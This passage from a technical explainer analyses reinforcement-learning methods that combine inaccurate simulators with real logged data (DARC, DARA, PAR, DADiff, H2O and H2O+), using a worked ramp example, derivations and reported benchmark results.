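so the detour's corrected value is 0.1 − 1.15 = −1.05. The robot takes the ramp and gives up 0.3 in real success. The average correction is never positive, so it can lower an action's value but never raise it. *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* (2023) accordingly calls reward modification practical only if some policy performs well in both environments. Recovering the detour would take a method that changes the simulated transitions themselves, as *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) does.

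The penalty also fails when the simulator is wrong by the same amount everywhere. If the simulator steadily pushes a walking robot to the right and the real floor does not, every action has the same gap, so the penalty subtracts the same amount from each and leaves their ranking unchanged. The policy learns to lean left, which keeps the robot on a straight line in the simulator but makes it veer left in reality.

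*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024) attributes this kind of failure to DARC's derivation. DARC trains a policy whose simulated trajectories resemble the best real ones, but the same policy produces different trajectories under real dynamics and usually performs worse. The paper therefore uses DARC's simulated trajectories as demonstrations and trains a second policy to reproduce them in the real environment.

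An archery experiment by Eysenbach and colleagues appears to contradict this, but it averages rewards differently from DARC. The simulator is a windy outdoor range, where the best shot aims to the left, and the real environment is an indoor range, where the best shot is straight. The corrected reward, computed from windy shots, favoured angles that work indoors. The experiment scored each angle by the logarithm of the average of exp(reward) over its shots. With that formula, the correction reproduces the indoor result exactly if the ratios are exact. DARC maximizes a plain average instead. If the wind displaces arrows in the same way at every angle, the average correction is the same for all of them, so DARC would still aim left.

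### Correcting a second log

*DARA* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2022) applies the same correction when the inaccurate source is also a fixed log. In one of its examples, a hospital may have few records for one patient but many for others with the same condition, whose bodies respond somewhat differently. DARA trains the two classifiers on both logs, subtracts a multiple of log(P_wrong/P_real) from every reward in the log with the wrong dynamics, and then runs an existing offline algorithm on both logs. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for learning under mismatched dynamics, describes DARA as exactly the offline version of DARC.

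DARA computes the correction once, before it trains the policy, so classifier errors stay in the data. It also relies on the offline algorithm to handle actions that neither log contains. Part of its theory assumes deterministic dynamics, in which case the correction is finite only because the classifiers' estimates are inexact.

Liu and colleagues tested DARA on standard logs from Hopper and Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. They kept 10% of each real log and added a log ten times that size from a robot with a different body mass. These are the normalized scores with CQL as the offline algorithm, averaged over five runs:

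| Behaviour in the logs | Full real log | 10% of it | 10% plus wrong-mass log | The same with DARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre | 58.0 | 43.0 | 44.9 | 59.3 |
| Hopper, mediocre and expert | 98.7 | 59.7 | 53.6 | 99.7 |
| Hopper, replay of early training | 48.6 | 9.6 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Walker2d, mediocre | 79.2 | 42.9 | 80.0 | 81.7 |
| Walker2d, mediocre and expert | 111.0 | 49.5 | 63.5 | 93.3 |

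On the mixed Hopper log, the extra data hurt performance without DARA's correction, but with it the data made up for the missing 90% of the real log. On the mediocre Walker2d log, the wrong-mass data worked almost as well without the correction. On the Hopper replay log, the correction recovered only about 2 of the 8 points that the extra data had lost. Across six offline algorithms and eight logs, the correction raised the score in 44 of 48 comparisons.

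These returns don't show which transitions received the penalty. Liu and colleagues checked this in two smaller tests. On a map with an obstacle that exists only in reality, DARA gave low Q-values to the moves the obstacle blocks. In the other test, a four-legged robot's real leg had half the simulated range of motion, and the reward correction along one recorded trajectory was negative on transitions that the real leg could not reproduce.

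### Penalties without classifiers

PAR replaces the classifiers with encoders, networks that compress states and actions into shorter lists of numbers called representations. The encoders learn from real transitions to predict the representation of the next state. PAR then penalizes a simulated transition by the squared distance between this prediction and the representation of the simulated next state. In *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation by Capturing Representation Mismatch*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) prove that this mismatch between representations bounds the difference between a policy's performance in the two environments. PAR uses the representations only for the penalty, and the policy and Q-function use the ordinary state.

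PAR was designed for training that includes some new real trials. The ODRL benchmark of Lyu and colleagues adapts it to a live simulator and a fixed real log by adding a term that trains the policy to imitate logged actions.

In *DADiff*, the most recent version of the idea, Chen, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) compute the penalty with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data. They add random noise to the next state of real transitions, at up to 100 levels of strength, and train the network to predict the noise, given the state and action. To score a simulated transition, they add noise to its next state in the same way and have the network predict it. The network predicts the noise well if the real system would also produce that next state. The penalty is the weighted sum of the squared prediction errors over all levels.

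Chen and colleagues tested it on sixteen tasks in which the real robot differed from the simulated one in its joints, limbs, friction or gravity. Each method had a million simulated steps and 100,000 fresh real ones. They report an average improvement of 8.7% in a comparison with DARC, PAR and a method that reweights transitions. The largest improvement was 42.3%, on a HalfCheetah with a damaged back thigh.

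All the reward penalties did poorly on three tasks, including a HalfCheetah without thighs. There, the same diffusion score worked much better as a filter that kept the most realistic transitions and left their rewards unchanged. Chen and colleagues suggest that the policy learns what to avoid from low-reward transitions, and that the filter preserves more of these than the penalties do. They base this on the distribution of rewards after each method and did not test it by removing those transitions.

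The best penalty weight also varied from task to task, and a bad choice lowered performance considerably. A developer can compare several weights by running new real trials, but these aren't available when learning from a fixed log.

Chen and colleagues argue that PAR should perform poorly when the dynamics are random, because its theory assumes a one-to-one match between each state-action pair and its representation. They tested this by adding noise to the robots' actions. On a Hopper with damaged joints, PAR's return fell from 2,623 to between 2,329 and 2,406, while DADiff's stayed between 2,516 and 2,591. On a walker with a damaged foot, PAR's return went from 2,943 to 2,374, 2,826 and 1,614 as the noise increased, and DADiff's went from 3,390 to 2,879, 2,813 and 3,177. The walker results support the explanation only weakly, because the pattern is uneven and the standard deviations over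 five runs are several hundred.

Both penalties can be large where the dynamics gap is zero, because they also pick up the robot's own randomness. Suppose the real robot's next position varies with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and the simulator reproduces this perfectly. A network that predicts the average position still has a mean squared error of 100 square centimetres, so a penalty on squared distance is large. DADiff's formula avoids this only when the state and action fully determine the next state, since otherwise even a perfect network can't separate the added noise from the robot's own variation. The extra penalty hardly matters if the randomness is the same everywhere, but if it varies, the policy avoids unpredictable places as well as badly simulated ones. DARC gives no penalty in this example, because its ratio is 1 when the simulator matches the robot.

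### Uncertainty and the dynamics gap

MOPO and MOReL, two methods from 2020, also penalize a policy for entering doubtful regions, but they base the penalty on a learned model's uncertainty rather than a simulator's dynamics gap. Each fits a model of real transitions to the log and trains the policy in that model instead of a given simulator. MOPO changes the reward to r − αu, where u(s, a) is the model's estimated uncertainty and α is a weight. MOReL trains several models and, where they disagree too much, ends the trajectory with a low reward.

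Uncertainty measures how much information about reality the algorithm lacks, while the gap measures the error of a particular simulator. For an example where the two differ, suppose the log holds 10,000 ramp attempts, and add a tunnel that succeeds with probability 0.8 both in the simulator and in reality.

| Route | Logged attempts | Uncertainty of a model fitted to the log | True gap of the simulator |
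|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 10,000 | Low (standard error 0.005) | 0.37 nats |
| Tunnel | 2 | High (standard error 0.28) | 0 |

On the ramp, a model fitted to the log predicts a success rate close to 0.5, so MOPO does not need to penalize it. The simulator still predicts 0.9, so training in it requires the gap penalty. In the tunnel, MOPO's penalty is high and may drive the policy away, while an ideal gap penalty would let the policy learn from the simulator, which is accurate there. In practice, two logged attempts are too few to estimate the gap reliably, so a gap penalty, like MOPO's, works well only where uncertainty about reality is low.

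Using one measure in place of the other can therefore fail badly. MOPO's theory assumes that u is at least as large as the model's error. Liu and colleagues point out that this assumption is too strong for a model fitted to data from the wrong dynamics, because its error does not shrink as the data grow. Several models trained on a million simulated ramp attempts would all predict 0.9, so their disagreement would be close to zero even though their error would be 0.4.

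Liu and colleagues derive a reward with both penalties, r − ηλ · log(P_wrong/P_real) − λu, where η and λ are weights. For u they use the largest standard deviation predicted by any of the models, which, like the penalties of PAR and DADiff, also includes the environment's own randomness. In their tests with MOPO, adding the gap penalty raised the average score over the eight Hopper and Walker2d logs from 3.9 with the uncertainty penalty alone to 8.7. MOPO with the full real logs averaged 30.7, so the two penalties together fell far short of making up for the missing real data.

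The two penalties also differ for a ramp that nobody has tried. The estimated gap may be zero by accident, whereas a model's uncertainty should be high. An uncertainty penalty therefore covers the case where the gap penalty is least reliable, but it discourages everything unfamiliar. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Penalization* that this also suppresses unfamiliar actions that would have been improvements. Their method, which uses a log and no simulator, penalizes an unfamiliar action only if its predicted next state is unfamiliar or worse than the one the best familiar action leads to. Otherwise, it gives the action a bonus. The prediction comes from a model fitted to the same log, so it is least reliable for unfamiliar actions, which are the ones the method needs it for.

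## Penalties on the learned values of simulated actions

Like CQL, H2O puts its penalty into the training objective for the Q-function, and it leaves the simulator's rewards unchanged. One term lowers the Q-values of simulated state-action pairs with a large estimated dynamics gap, and an opposite term raises the Q-values of logged pairs. Together, the terms are equivalent to changing the reward by an amount that depends on the logged data and the policy as well as on the gap.

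### From CQL's penalty to H2O's

CQL lowers the learned values of the policy's actions and raises those of the logged actions. It does both only at states in the log, so neither adjustment directly affects values at states that only the simulator has visited. Niu and colleagues saw that the same scheme could handle two sources of data by lowering values for the unreliable source and raising them for the reliable one.

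COMBO, an earlier method by Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), takes a similar approach. It fits a model to a log, runs the policy in the model, lowers the Q-values of the state-action pairs this generates and raises those of the logged pairs. How much it lowers a generated pair's Q-value depends on how often the policy visits that pair, whether or not the model is accurate there. Yu and colleagues deliberately avoided estimating the model's error. On two simulated robot tasks, a common uncertainty estimate had predicted that error poorly, and they argued that a method could do without one. Niu and colleagues returned to estimating error, but for a given simulator, so that they could lower Q-values where the simulator is wrong.

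H2O looks for the Q-function that minimizes

β · [average Q-value under d − average Q-value of the logged pairs − KL(d‖ω)] + Bellman error,

where d is the probability distribution over state-action pairs that makes the bracket as large as possible. The gap weight ω(s, a) is the estimated gap u(s, a) divided by the sum of the gaps over all pairs, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Bellman error covers logged and simulated transitions, with the dynamics ratio correcting the simulated ones.

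Without the KL term, d would put all its probability on the pair with the highest Q-value, whatever the gap there. The KL term penalizes d for differing from ω and so draws it towards high-gap pairs. *Dealing with the Unknown* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2021) had used the same construction to learn from a log without a simulator. It replaced ω with a distribution that gave more probability to states where several learned models disagreed more, so training lowered the values of unfamiliar states.

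### Solving the inner maximization

For a fixed Q-function, finding d means maximizing

sum over all pairs of d · [Q − log(d/ω)],

with the probabilities in d adding up to one. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one pair to another cannot raise the total. This requires Q − log(d/ω) to have the same value c at every pair. Solving for d gives ω · exp(Q) · exp(−c), and because d must sum to one,

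d(s, a) = ω(s, a) · exp(Q(s, a)) / [sum over all pairs of ω · exp(Q)]

The constant c is the logarithm of that sum. Since the expression in the maximization equals c at every pair, its average under d is also c, and the objective becomes

β · [log(sum over all pairs of ω · exp(Q)) − average Q-value of the logged pairs] + Bellman error

The first term in the bracket is a weighted soft maximum, which lies between the ω-weighted average of the Q-values and the highest Q-value. Training pushes each pair's Q-value down in proportion to d, so the push is stronger for pairs with a large gap, a high Q-value or both. Li and colleagues say they include the value because a state whose value is already low needs less of a penalty.

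How closely the push follows the gap depends on the scale of the rewards. For example, two pairs with gap weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and Q-values of 0.5 and 0.8 receive 87% and 13% of the push, close to their weights. If all rewards are multiplied by 100, the Q-values become 50 and 80, and the second pair receives almost all of the push even though the first has most of the gap.

Doubling a pair's gap has the same effect as adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to its Q-value. On HalfCheetah, H2O's better policies earn about 7 points per step, which at γ = 0.99 corresponds to Q-values around 700. Q-values therefore probably differ by much more than 0.69 between simulated states, so most of the penalty should fall on the highest-valued pairs in a batch. The gap would mainly affect how the penalty is divided between pairs of nearly equal value.

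Niu and colleagues compare the soft maximum to robust optimization, which prepares for the worst case and, they say, often gives better results under uncertainty. The soft maximum is a sensible safeguard because overestimated values tend to be among the highest. But it makes the penalty follow the dynamics gap less closely than the symbol ω suggests.

They also tested a version with the ω-weighted average in place of the soft maximum, on HalfCheetah with three logs and three kinds of simulator error. The soft maximum had the higher return in six of the nine combinations. In five of the nine, the two versions were less than 250 points apart, on returns of about 4,700 to 7,200. The largest difference was 2,019 points, in a case where the averaging version's returns had a standard deviation of 2,878 over three runs. If the two versions push down different pairs, the similar returns suggest that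 performance on most of these tasks doesn't depend much on exactly which pairs are pushed down.

### The training loop

Niu and colleagues built H2O on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains a policy network and a Q-network together. H2O adds the two classifiers and a buffer for simulated transitions, which starts out empty. Each round of training has these steps:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and add the transitions to the buffer.
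2. Update the transition classifier on logged and simulated transitions.
3. Update the state-action classifier on the same two sources.
4. Draw a batch from each source, use the classifiers to calculate the gap and the dynamics ratio for the simulated transitions, normalize the gaps into weights, and update the Q-network to reduce the objective.
5. Update the policy towards actions with higher Q-values, with an entropy bonus, using states from both sources.
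6. At regular intervals, move a second copy of the Q-network 0.5% of the way towards the current one.

The slow-moving copy supplies the next-state values on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, so the target doesn't jump with every update.

When states and actions are continuous, H2O cannot sum over every state-action pair. Instead, it calculates both the weights and the soft maximum over the simulated transitions in the batch, which has 256 or 512 transitions in the benchmark tasks. Niu and colleagues keep ten times as many transitions in the simulation buffer as in the log, aiming to make a batch resemble an even sample of all states and actions. However, the buffer contains only what past and present policies did in the simulator, so it over-represents the states they visited often.

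### The equivalent reward adjustment

To derive the Q-values that this objective produces, Niu and colleagues replace the soft maximum with the ω-weighted average and assume a table with a separate Q-value for each state-action pair. They justify the replacement by bounding the difference between the two, which they expect to be small enough if the Q-values are large and lie in a narrow range. Only the narrow range reduces the difference, because adding the same constant to every Q-value raises the soft maximum and the average equally.

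Let d_data be a pair's share of the log and d_policy its share of the simulated transitions. The part of the objective that involves this pair's Q-value is

β · (ω − d_data) · Q + ½ · (d_data + d_policy) · (Q − target)²

The target is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation under the real dynamics. Simulated and logged transitions share this target only because the dynamics ratio corrects the simulated ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives

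Q = target − β · (ω − d_data) / (d_data + d_policy)

In the numerator, ω is the pair's share of the total dynamics gap and d_data is its share of the logged data. The pair's Q-value falls if ω is larger than d_data and rises if it is smaller. The denominator is the amount of training data that holds the Q-value at its target, so the same numerator changes the Q-value more when there is little data on the pair.

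Training subtracts this term at every update, which has the same effect as changing the reward in both the simulator and the log from r to r − β · (ω − d_data)/(d_data + d_policy). DARC's average correction at each state-action pair depends only on the dynamics of the two environments, while H2O's also depends on the logged data and the current policy.

Yu and colleagues derived a formula of the same form for COMBO, with the share of model-generated pairs in place of ω. When every simulated transition in a batch has the same gap, H2O's weights are all equal, and the averaging version applies essentially COMBO's penalty. With the soft maximum, the formula also has the same form, but with d in place of ω.

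In the ramp example, the gap is 0.37 nats on the ramp and 0 on the detour, so ω is 1 for the ramp and 0 for the detour. The ramp makes up 10% of the log and the detour 90%. If the policy tries both routes equally often in the simulator and β is 0.1, the adjustments are

ramp: 0.1 · (1 − 0.1) / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.15

detour: 0.1 · (0 − 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ −0.06

| Route | Value in the simulator | Target under real dynamics | Value H2O learns |
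|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Detour | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The ramp's value is now below its true success rate, and the detour's lead has grown from 0.30 to 0.51, so the policy avoids the ramp. The value penalty accounts for only 0.15 of the 0.55 drop in the ramp's value, and the dynamics ratio in the Bellman error accounts for the other 0.40.

The detour's value has risen above its true success rate. Some such increase is unavoidable because ω and the log shares each sum to one, so ω cannot exceed d_data at one pair without falling below it at another. The two adjustments cancel when each is weighted by the amount of training data behind it, since 0.6 · 0.15 for the ramp and 1.4 · 0.064 for the detour both round to 0.09. Averaged over all the training data, H2O's reward adjustment is zero for any β. A larger β increases the differences between pairs without making the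 adjustment more pessimistic on average.

### Relative weights

Normalizing the gaps discards their absolute size. Suppose another simulator has a gap of 3.7 nats on both routes. Each route then has a weight of 0.5, and the ramp's penalty is

0.1 · (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.6 ≈ 0.07,

less than half of what it was when the gap was a tenth as large. The detour still gets a boost of 0.03, although the simulator is now badly wrong there too. The total push is β in both cases, so a simulator that is wrong everywhere gets no more of it than one that is wrong in a single corner.

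At the other extreme, a simulator that is perfect except for a gap of 0.001 nats on the ramp gives the ramp a weight of 1 and the full penalty of 0.15. If the simulator is perfect everywhere and the classifiers detect this, all the gaps equal H2O's lower limit and the weights are equal again. The ramp then loses 0.07 because it is rare in the log. If the ramp really succeeded with probability 0.9, any β above about 0.105 would make the detour look better, which is the same error CQL produced in the first section.

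The same effect occurs from batch to batch. A transition with a moderate gap can carry most of the weight in a batch of otherwise accurate transitions and very little in a batch with several extreme errors. The weights can indicate which simulated transitions in a batch are least realistic, but not whether the simulator as a whole is reliable, so whoever sets β has to judge that separately. The dynamics ratio in the Bellman error does not have this problem because the algorithm never normalizes it across a batch.

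### How the policy's own behaviour changes the penalty

The denominator contains d_policy, so in the formula the penalty on a pair shrinks as the policy visits it more often. With β = 0.1, the example gives these values:

| Share of simulated attempts on the ramp | Learned value of the ramp | Learned value of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.40 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.42 | 0.90 |

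The policy prefers the detour in every row. As it abandons the ramp, the ramp's penalty grows from 0.08 to 0.90, which pushes the policy further away from the ramp. In CQL, by contrast, the penalty on an action grows as the policy favours it. H2O's penalty is weakest on the actions the policy currently exploits, because the many simulated attempts at those actions hold their Q-values at the target. This is harmless if the target is right, but if the dynamics ratio is wrong, the attempts hold the Q-values at a wrong target, with less of a penalty to offset the error.

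Batch sampling weakens this effect. Suppose two ramps, neither in the log, have the same gap and a gap weight of 0.5 each, and the policy makes 60% of its simulated attempts on the first and 20% on the second. The formula gives the first ramp a penalty of 0.83β and the second a penalty of 2.5β. In a batch, however, three times as many transitions come from the first ramp, and each transition has its own weight. The first ramp therefore receives three quarters of the push, and both penalties are 1.25β.

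For any unlogged pair, the averaging version's penalty in a batch is β times the pair's gap divided by the batch's average gap. This is closer to how a penalty that follows the gap should behave, but it is still relative to the batch's average.

If the classifiers miss an error, the formula can leave a simulated value unchanged. For an untried ramp with an estimated gap of zero, ω and d_data are both zero, so the adjustment is zero. If the classifiers also give a dynamics ratio of 1, the ramp keeps its simulated value of 0.9. Suppose the detour makes up the entire log and a third of the simulated attempts, and another route carries all the gap weight. The detour's value then rises to 0.875, so the policy takes the ramp.

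Niu and colleagues describe H2O as conservative both where the dynamics gap is large and where the log has little or no data. But it is conservative where data is scarce only if the estimated gap there is above zero, because being absent from the log does not by itself lower a state-action pair's value.

For a robot that is already on the ramp, H2O's adjustment does little to identify the safest action. It can change the ranking of driving on, braking and backing down only if these actions differ in their dynamics gaps or in their shares of the log or of simulated attempts. If the drivers in the log mostly drove on, that action gets the smallest penalty or a boost. Favoring it may be right if the drivers were skilled, but the adjustment reflects what they usually did, not how a real robot responds on the slope. Any information about the slope has to come through the corrected target.

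### The case for optimism

Niu and colleagues acknowledge that H2O overestimates Q-values where the logged data is dense and the gap weight is small. They argue that this can help, because it encourages exploration in these "good" regions and may reduce variance during training.

The exploration argument is weak if exploration means gathering information about unfamiliar states. A boost for logged behaviour makes the policy repeat that behaviour in the simulator, and simulated data adds the least when it covers behaviour already in the log. When the log came from a policy that acted at random, Niu and colleagues halved β to encourage exploration in the simulator, they said, so the adjustment as a whole, including the boost, evidently held exploration back in that case. Four of them later worked on a successor to H2O. In *H2O+*, Niu, Ji and colleagues (2023) list the lack of any design for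 exploration among H2O's drawbacks and say that its excessive conservatism keeps the policy from covering enough states and actions. They had reason to stress H2O's faults because they were introducing a replacement, but their criticism is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim.

Lower variance is more plausible, since a policy that stays close to the logged data trains on values that real transitions help constrain. The experiments didn't isolate this effect.

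A better defence is that the boost draws the policy back towards behaviour supported by real evidence, which is cautious even though it raises the estimates. In the example, the boost adds 0.06 to the detour's lead. COMBO has the same property. It does not underestimate the value of every logged state, and may even overestimate some, which Yu and colleagues present as an advantage over CQL.

The formula also limits the overestimation. Even when ω is zero, the boost is β · d_data/(d_data + d_policy), which is never more than β per step. With γ = 0.99, boosts along a trajectory can add at most 100β to a Q-value. The penalty has no such limit and grows as the data on a pair becomes scarcer. The formula can therefore penalize a few rare pairs strongly while slightly boosting a large part of the log.

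Even a small boost can change the choice between two good options. Suppose there is also a tunnel that succeeds with probability 0.84 both in the simulator and in reality, but nobody has tried it in the real environment. Its gap weight and log share are both zero, so its value stays at 0.84. The detour's value rises to 0.87 if the policy tries all three routes equally often, and to 0.85 if it takes only the detour. The policy therefore settles on the detour, whose real success probability is 0.04 lower than the tunnel's, even though the simulator was accurate about the tunnel. Finding such unlogged improvements is the main reason to use a simulator.

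The boost can also raise the value of poor actions, because it depends on how often the logged policy took an action, regardless of the reward it earned. With the log of random behaviour, it would raise the value of acting at random, which may be another reason why a smaller β suited that log.

### Choosing β

Niu and colleagues set β to 0.01 in their simulated tasks, apart from the random logs. On a real robot that balances on two wheels, they used 0.1 for standing still and 1.0 for moving straight. In the ramp example, with equal simulated attempts, these values give:

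| β | Learned value of the ramp | Learned value of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.485 | 0.806 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| 1.0 | −1.00 | 1.44 |

With β = 1.0, both estimates are impossible as success rates, but the policy still makes the right choice. With β = 0.01, the estimates are close to the truth, and the right choice depends almost entirely on the corrected target. If the correction failed and every simulated ramp attempt counted in full, the ramp's target would be 0.83. A β of 0.1 would lower this to 0.68, and the policy would still take the detour, but a β of 0.01 would lower it only to 0.82, and the policy would take the ramp.

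These comparisons depend on the reward scale, because β is in the same units as the Q-values. On HalfCheetah, a β of 0.01 is very small: the penalty in the formula averages 0.01 points per step for simulated transitions that the log does not cover, while a good policy earns about 7 points per step. The soft maximum can concentrate the penalty. If a single transition in a batch of 256 received all of it, that transition would lose about 2.6 points. This would flatten some of the highest peaks in the Q-function but hardly change the values of most simulated transitions.

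On the robot, the reward for standing still was 30 per step minus penalties for tilting, moving and using the motors. For moving straight, it was 15 minus penalties for missing the target speed and using the motors. Most of each reward is a constant that the robot receives however well it is controlled. In the log for moving straight, rewards ranged from roughly 13 to 15, so a boost of up to 1 point per step could equal half the difference between the best and worst control. The value adjustment therefore had far more influence on this task than on HalfCheetah.

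Niu and colleagues say they raised β on the robot because the push and pull terms were too small to regulate the learned values enough, probably because the log was of good quality. They report no comparison of different β values on the same task, so it is unclear how sensitive the robot results are to β. They say H2O generally needs little tuning, and using one β for most of the simulated tasks supports this. But the robot tasks needed β values 10 and 100 times as large, and a developer who has only a log and a simulator cannot run the policy in reality to find out which β works.

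For this situation, Yu and colleagues give a rule in COMBO. They train with several values of β and other settings, then choose the combination with the lowest average Q-value on model-generated pairs minus the average on logged pairs. They take a low difference as a sign that the algorithm has not overestimated unfamiliar behaviour. The same rule could be used for H2O, but it would tend to favour a large β, because a stronger push and pull lowers that difference whether or not the simulator is wrong.

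## Reweighting simulated transitions and anchoring them to real data

In the ramp example, most of the drop in the ramp's value came from the dynamics ratio, which H2O uses to correct the Bellman error of simulated transitions. H2O's value penalty contributed less. The successor method, H2O+, keeps the correction but replaces the penalty with a value function learned from the log.

### Weighting the Bellman error

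In a simulated transition, the state, the action and the reward are all usable. The error is in the next state, whose value enters the Bellman target. Drawing a real next state instead would take a trial in the real environment. Niu and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one probability distribution from samples of another. Each sample gets a weight, which is its probability under the distribution of interest divided by its probability under the one that produced it. For a simulated next state, this weight is the dynamics ratio:

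Bellman error = ½ · average over the log of (Q − target)² + ½ · average over simulated transitions of [P_real(s′ | s, a) / P_sim(s′ | s, a)] · (Q − target)²

The simulator produces each next state with probability P_sim. Multiplying by the ratio P_real/P_sim cancels P_sim and leaves P_real, so the average is the same as if the next states had come from the real system.

On the ramp, 90% of simulated attempts succeed and get a weight of 0.56 each, while 10% fail and get a weight of 5 each. Successes contribute 0.9 · 0.56 ≈ 0.5 to the total weight, and failures contribute 0.1 · 5 = 0.5. The Q-value with the smallest weighted squared error is therefore 0.5, the real success rate. The policy takes the detour, which has a value of 0.8, without needing a penalty.

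Without the weights, the log pulls the ramp's value towards 0.5 and the simulator pulls it towards 0.9. The result depends on how much data each source has. If the ramp makes up 10% of the log and half of the simulated attempts, its value is

(0.1 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.9) / (0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.83,

and the policy drives up the ramp. The ramp's value passes 0.8 as soon as it makes up more than 30% of simulated attempts. A policy that happens to try the ramp often early in training therefore collects the simulated successes that keep it there.

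Each transition needs only one ratio because the Bellman equation involves only one step at a time. Reweighting whole trajectories would require multiplying the ratios of all their steps, and a ratio of 2 at each of 20 steps gives a weight of about a million. Sifaou and Simeone keep the one-step ratio in their extension of H2O to several simulators.

Niu and colleagues print the ratio inside the squared bracket, so an implementation that follows their published formula literally would square the weights too. With squared weights, the ramp's value estimated from simulated attempts alone would be 0.1, far below the true 0.5. The bracket is probably a notation error, because their derivation of the equivalent reward adjustment uses the ratio to the first power, as does the formula above.

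### Large ratios and the cap

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average, but a few samples may carry most of the weight. In 100 simulated ramp attempts, about 10 failures carry half the total weight. With 7 failures the estimated success rate is 0.60, and with 13 it is 0.43, though both counts are only about one standard deviation from the expected 10. The estimate from 100 weighted attempts is about as uncertain as one from 36 real attempts.

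The problem grows quickly as the simulator becomes more optimistic. Suppose simulated ramp attempts succeed with probability 0.99. A failure then has a ratio of 50, and 100 weighted attempts give only about as much information as 4 real ones. More than a third of such batches contain no failures, and in those the weighted estimate of the success rate is 1. When a failure does occur, it changes the Q-network 50 times as much as an unweighted transition would, so training becomes unstable as well as noisy.

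Niu and colleagues avoid this by limiting the ratio in the Bellman error to between 0.00001 and 1. The lower limit never takes effect, because the squeezed classifier scores already keep the ratio above 0.018. The upper limit lets H2O reduce the weight of simulated outcomes that are too common, but not increase the weight of outcomes that are too rare.

With exact ratios and this cap, a simulated ramp failure has a weight of 1 instead of 5. Simulated attempts alone would then give the ramp a value of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83, well above the true rate. The log brings it down. These are the values after pooling both sources, with half of the simulated attempts on the ramp:

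| Simulated success rate on the ramp | No ratio | Exact ratio | Ratio capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The capped ratio still leads to the detour in the first row, but to the ramp in the second. H2O's value penalty would then have to lower the ramp's value below the detour's. With β set to 0.1 it would, reducing the ramp's value to 0.59. With β at 0.01, the setting Niu and colleagues used in most simulated tasks, the ramp would stay at 0.82 and the detour at 0.81. The capped ratio, like the estimated gap, therefore has a problem when the simulator almost never produces a kind of failure that happens in reality.

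The cap also usefully reduces the weight of badly simulated state-action pairs relative to the logged data, whatever outcomes they produced. The exact ratios average 1 over the simulator's outcomes, so they change the balance between successes and failures without reducing the influence of simulated data as a whole. The capped ratios average to the overlap between the two distributions, which is 1 minus the share of probability that the simulator misplaces. This overlap is 0.6 on the ramp and 1 on the detour.

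### Reweighting cannot supply a missing next state

Importance sampling can only reweight outcomes that the simulator produces. If the simulator always puts the robot at 1.00 metres but the real robot ends up at 1.01, no choice of weights can correct the difference.

The same limit applies whenever states and actions are continuous, because the buffer almost never contains the same state and action twice. Each pair therefore has a single simulated next state and a single target. Multiplying its squared error by 0.1 leaves the target unchanged and only makes the Q-network fit it less closely when other data conflict with it. But the network also averages over similar pairs, so reweighting can still make some of the intended correction if the simulator is random and neighbouring transitions have different outcomes.

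HalfCheetah with doubled gravity has no such randomness. For this task, the ratio is better understood as a measure of trust that determines how strongly each simulated transition influences training relative to the logged data. Weighting transitions this way is useful, but the argument that next states behave "as if real" doesn't justify it.

Giving a simulated transition a low weight also doesn't necessarily lower its Q-value. If the transition gets almost no weight and the log has nothing similar, little data constrains its Q-value, and the network extrapolates it from other data, as it does when it learns from a log alone. H2O's value penalty covers this case, because the same small penalty moves a Q-value further when less weighted data constrains it.

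### What H2O's ablation measured

An ablation removes parts of a method one at a time to find out what each contributes. Niu and colleagues ran one on HalfCheetah with doubled gravity in the simulator. The log was the medium-replay dataset, which contains the experience of a policy on its way from random to mediocre performance. They varied the penalty and the ratio separately. These are average returns in the real environment, with standard deviations:

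| Value penalty | With the dynamics ratio | Without it | Loss from removing the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the estimated gap | 6,813 ± 289 | 4,721 ± 196 | 2,092 |
| Uniform over simulated pairs | 6,675 ± 179 | 5,223 ± 198 | 1,452 |
| None | 6,501 ± 147 | 5,290 ± 356 | 1,211 |

The ratio made the larger difference in every row. With the ratio in place, the full penalty added 312 points, or about 5%. A uniform penalty accounted for 174 of these, and making the penalty follow the gap added the other 138. If each version had five training runs, as in the main comparison, the standard error of such a difference is about 150 points. The 138 points could therefore easily be chance and the 312 are suggestive at best, but the 2,092-point difference is not in doubt.

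Niu and colleagues give the penalty more credit for the results in the table. They say the uniform version has a lower return because it fails to regulate Q-values where the gap is large, and they describe the drop in return from removing the penalty altogether as substantial. They also stress that the ratio is important, a claim the numbers support much better.

CQL trained only on the same log reached 5,774. All three versions with the ratio did better, and all three without it did worse. On this task, adding a buffer of a million uncorrected simulated transitions was therefore worse than using no simulator, whichever form the value penalty took.

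The penalty also helped in only one of the two columns. Without the ratio, the penalty that follows the gap lowered the return by 569 points compared with no penalty. The ramp example suggests it should have helped, since a penalty should be most useful when the targets are too optimistic. Niu and colleagues take the result as further evidence that correcting the Bellman error matters, but that does not explain why the penalty became harmful. The penalty may have distorted the ranking of actions whose targets were already inconsistent between the two sources, but Niu and colleagues did not test this or any other explanation.

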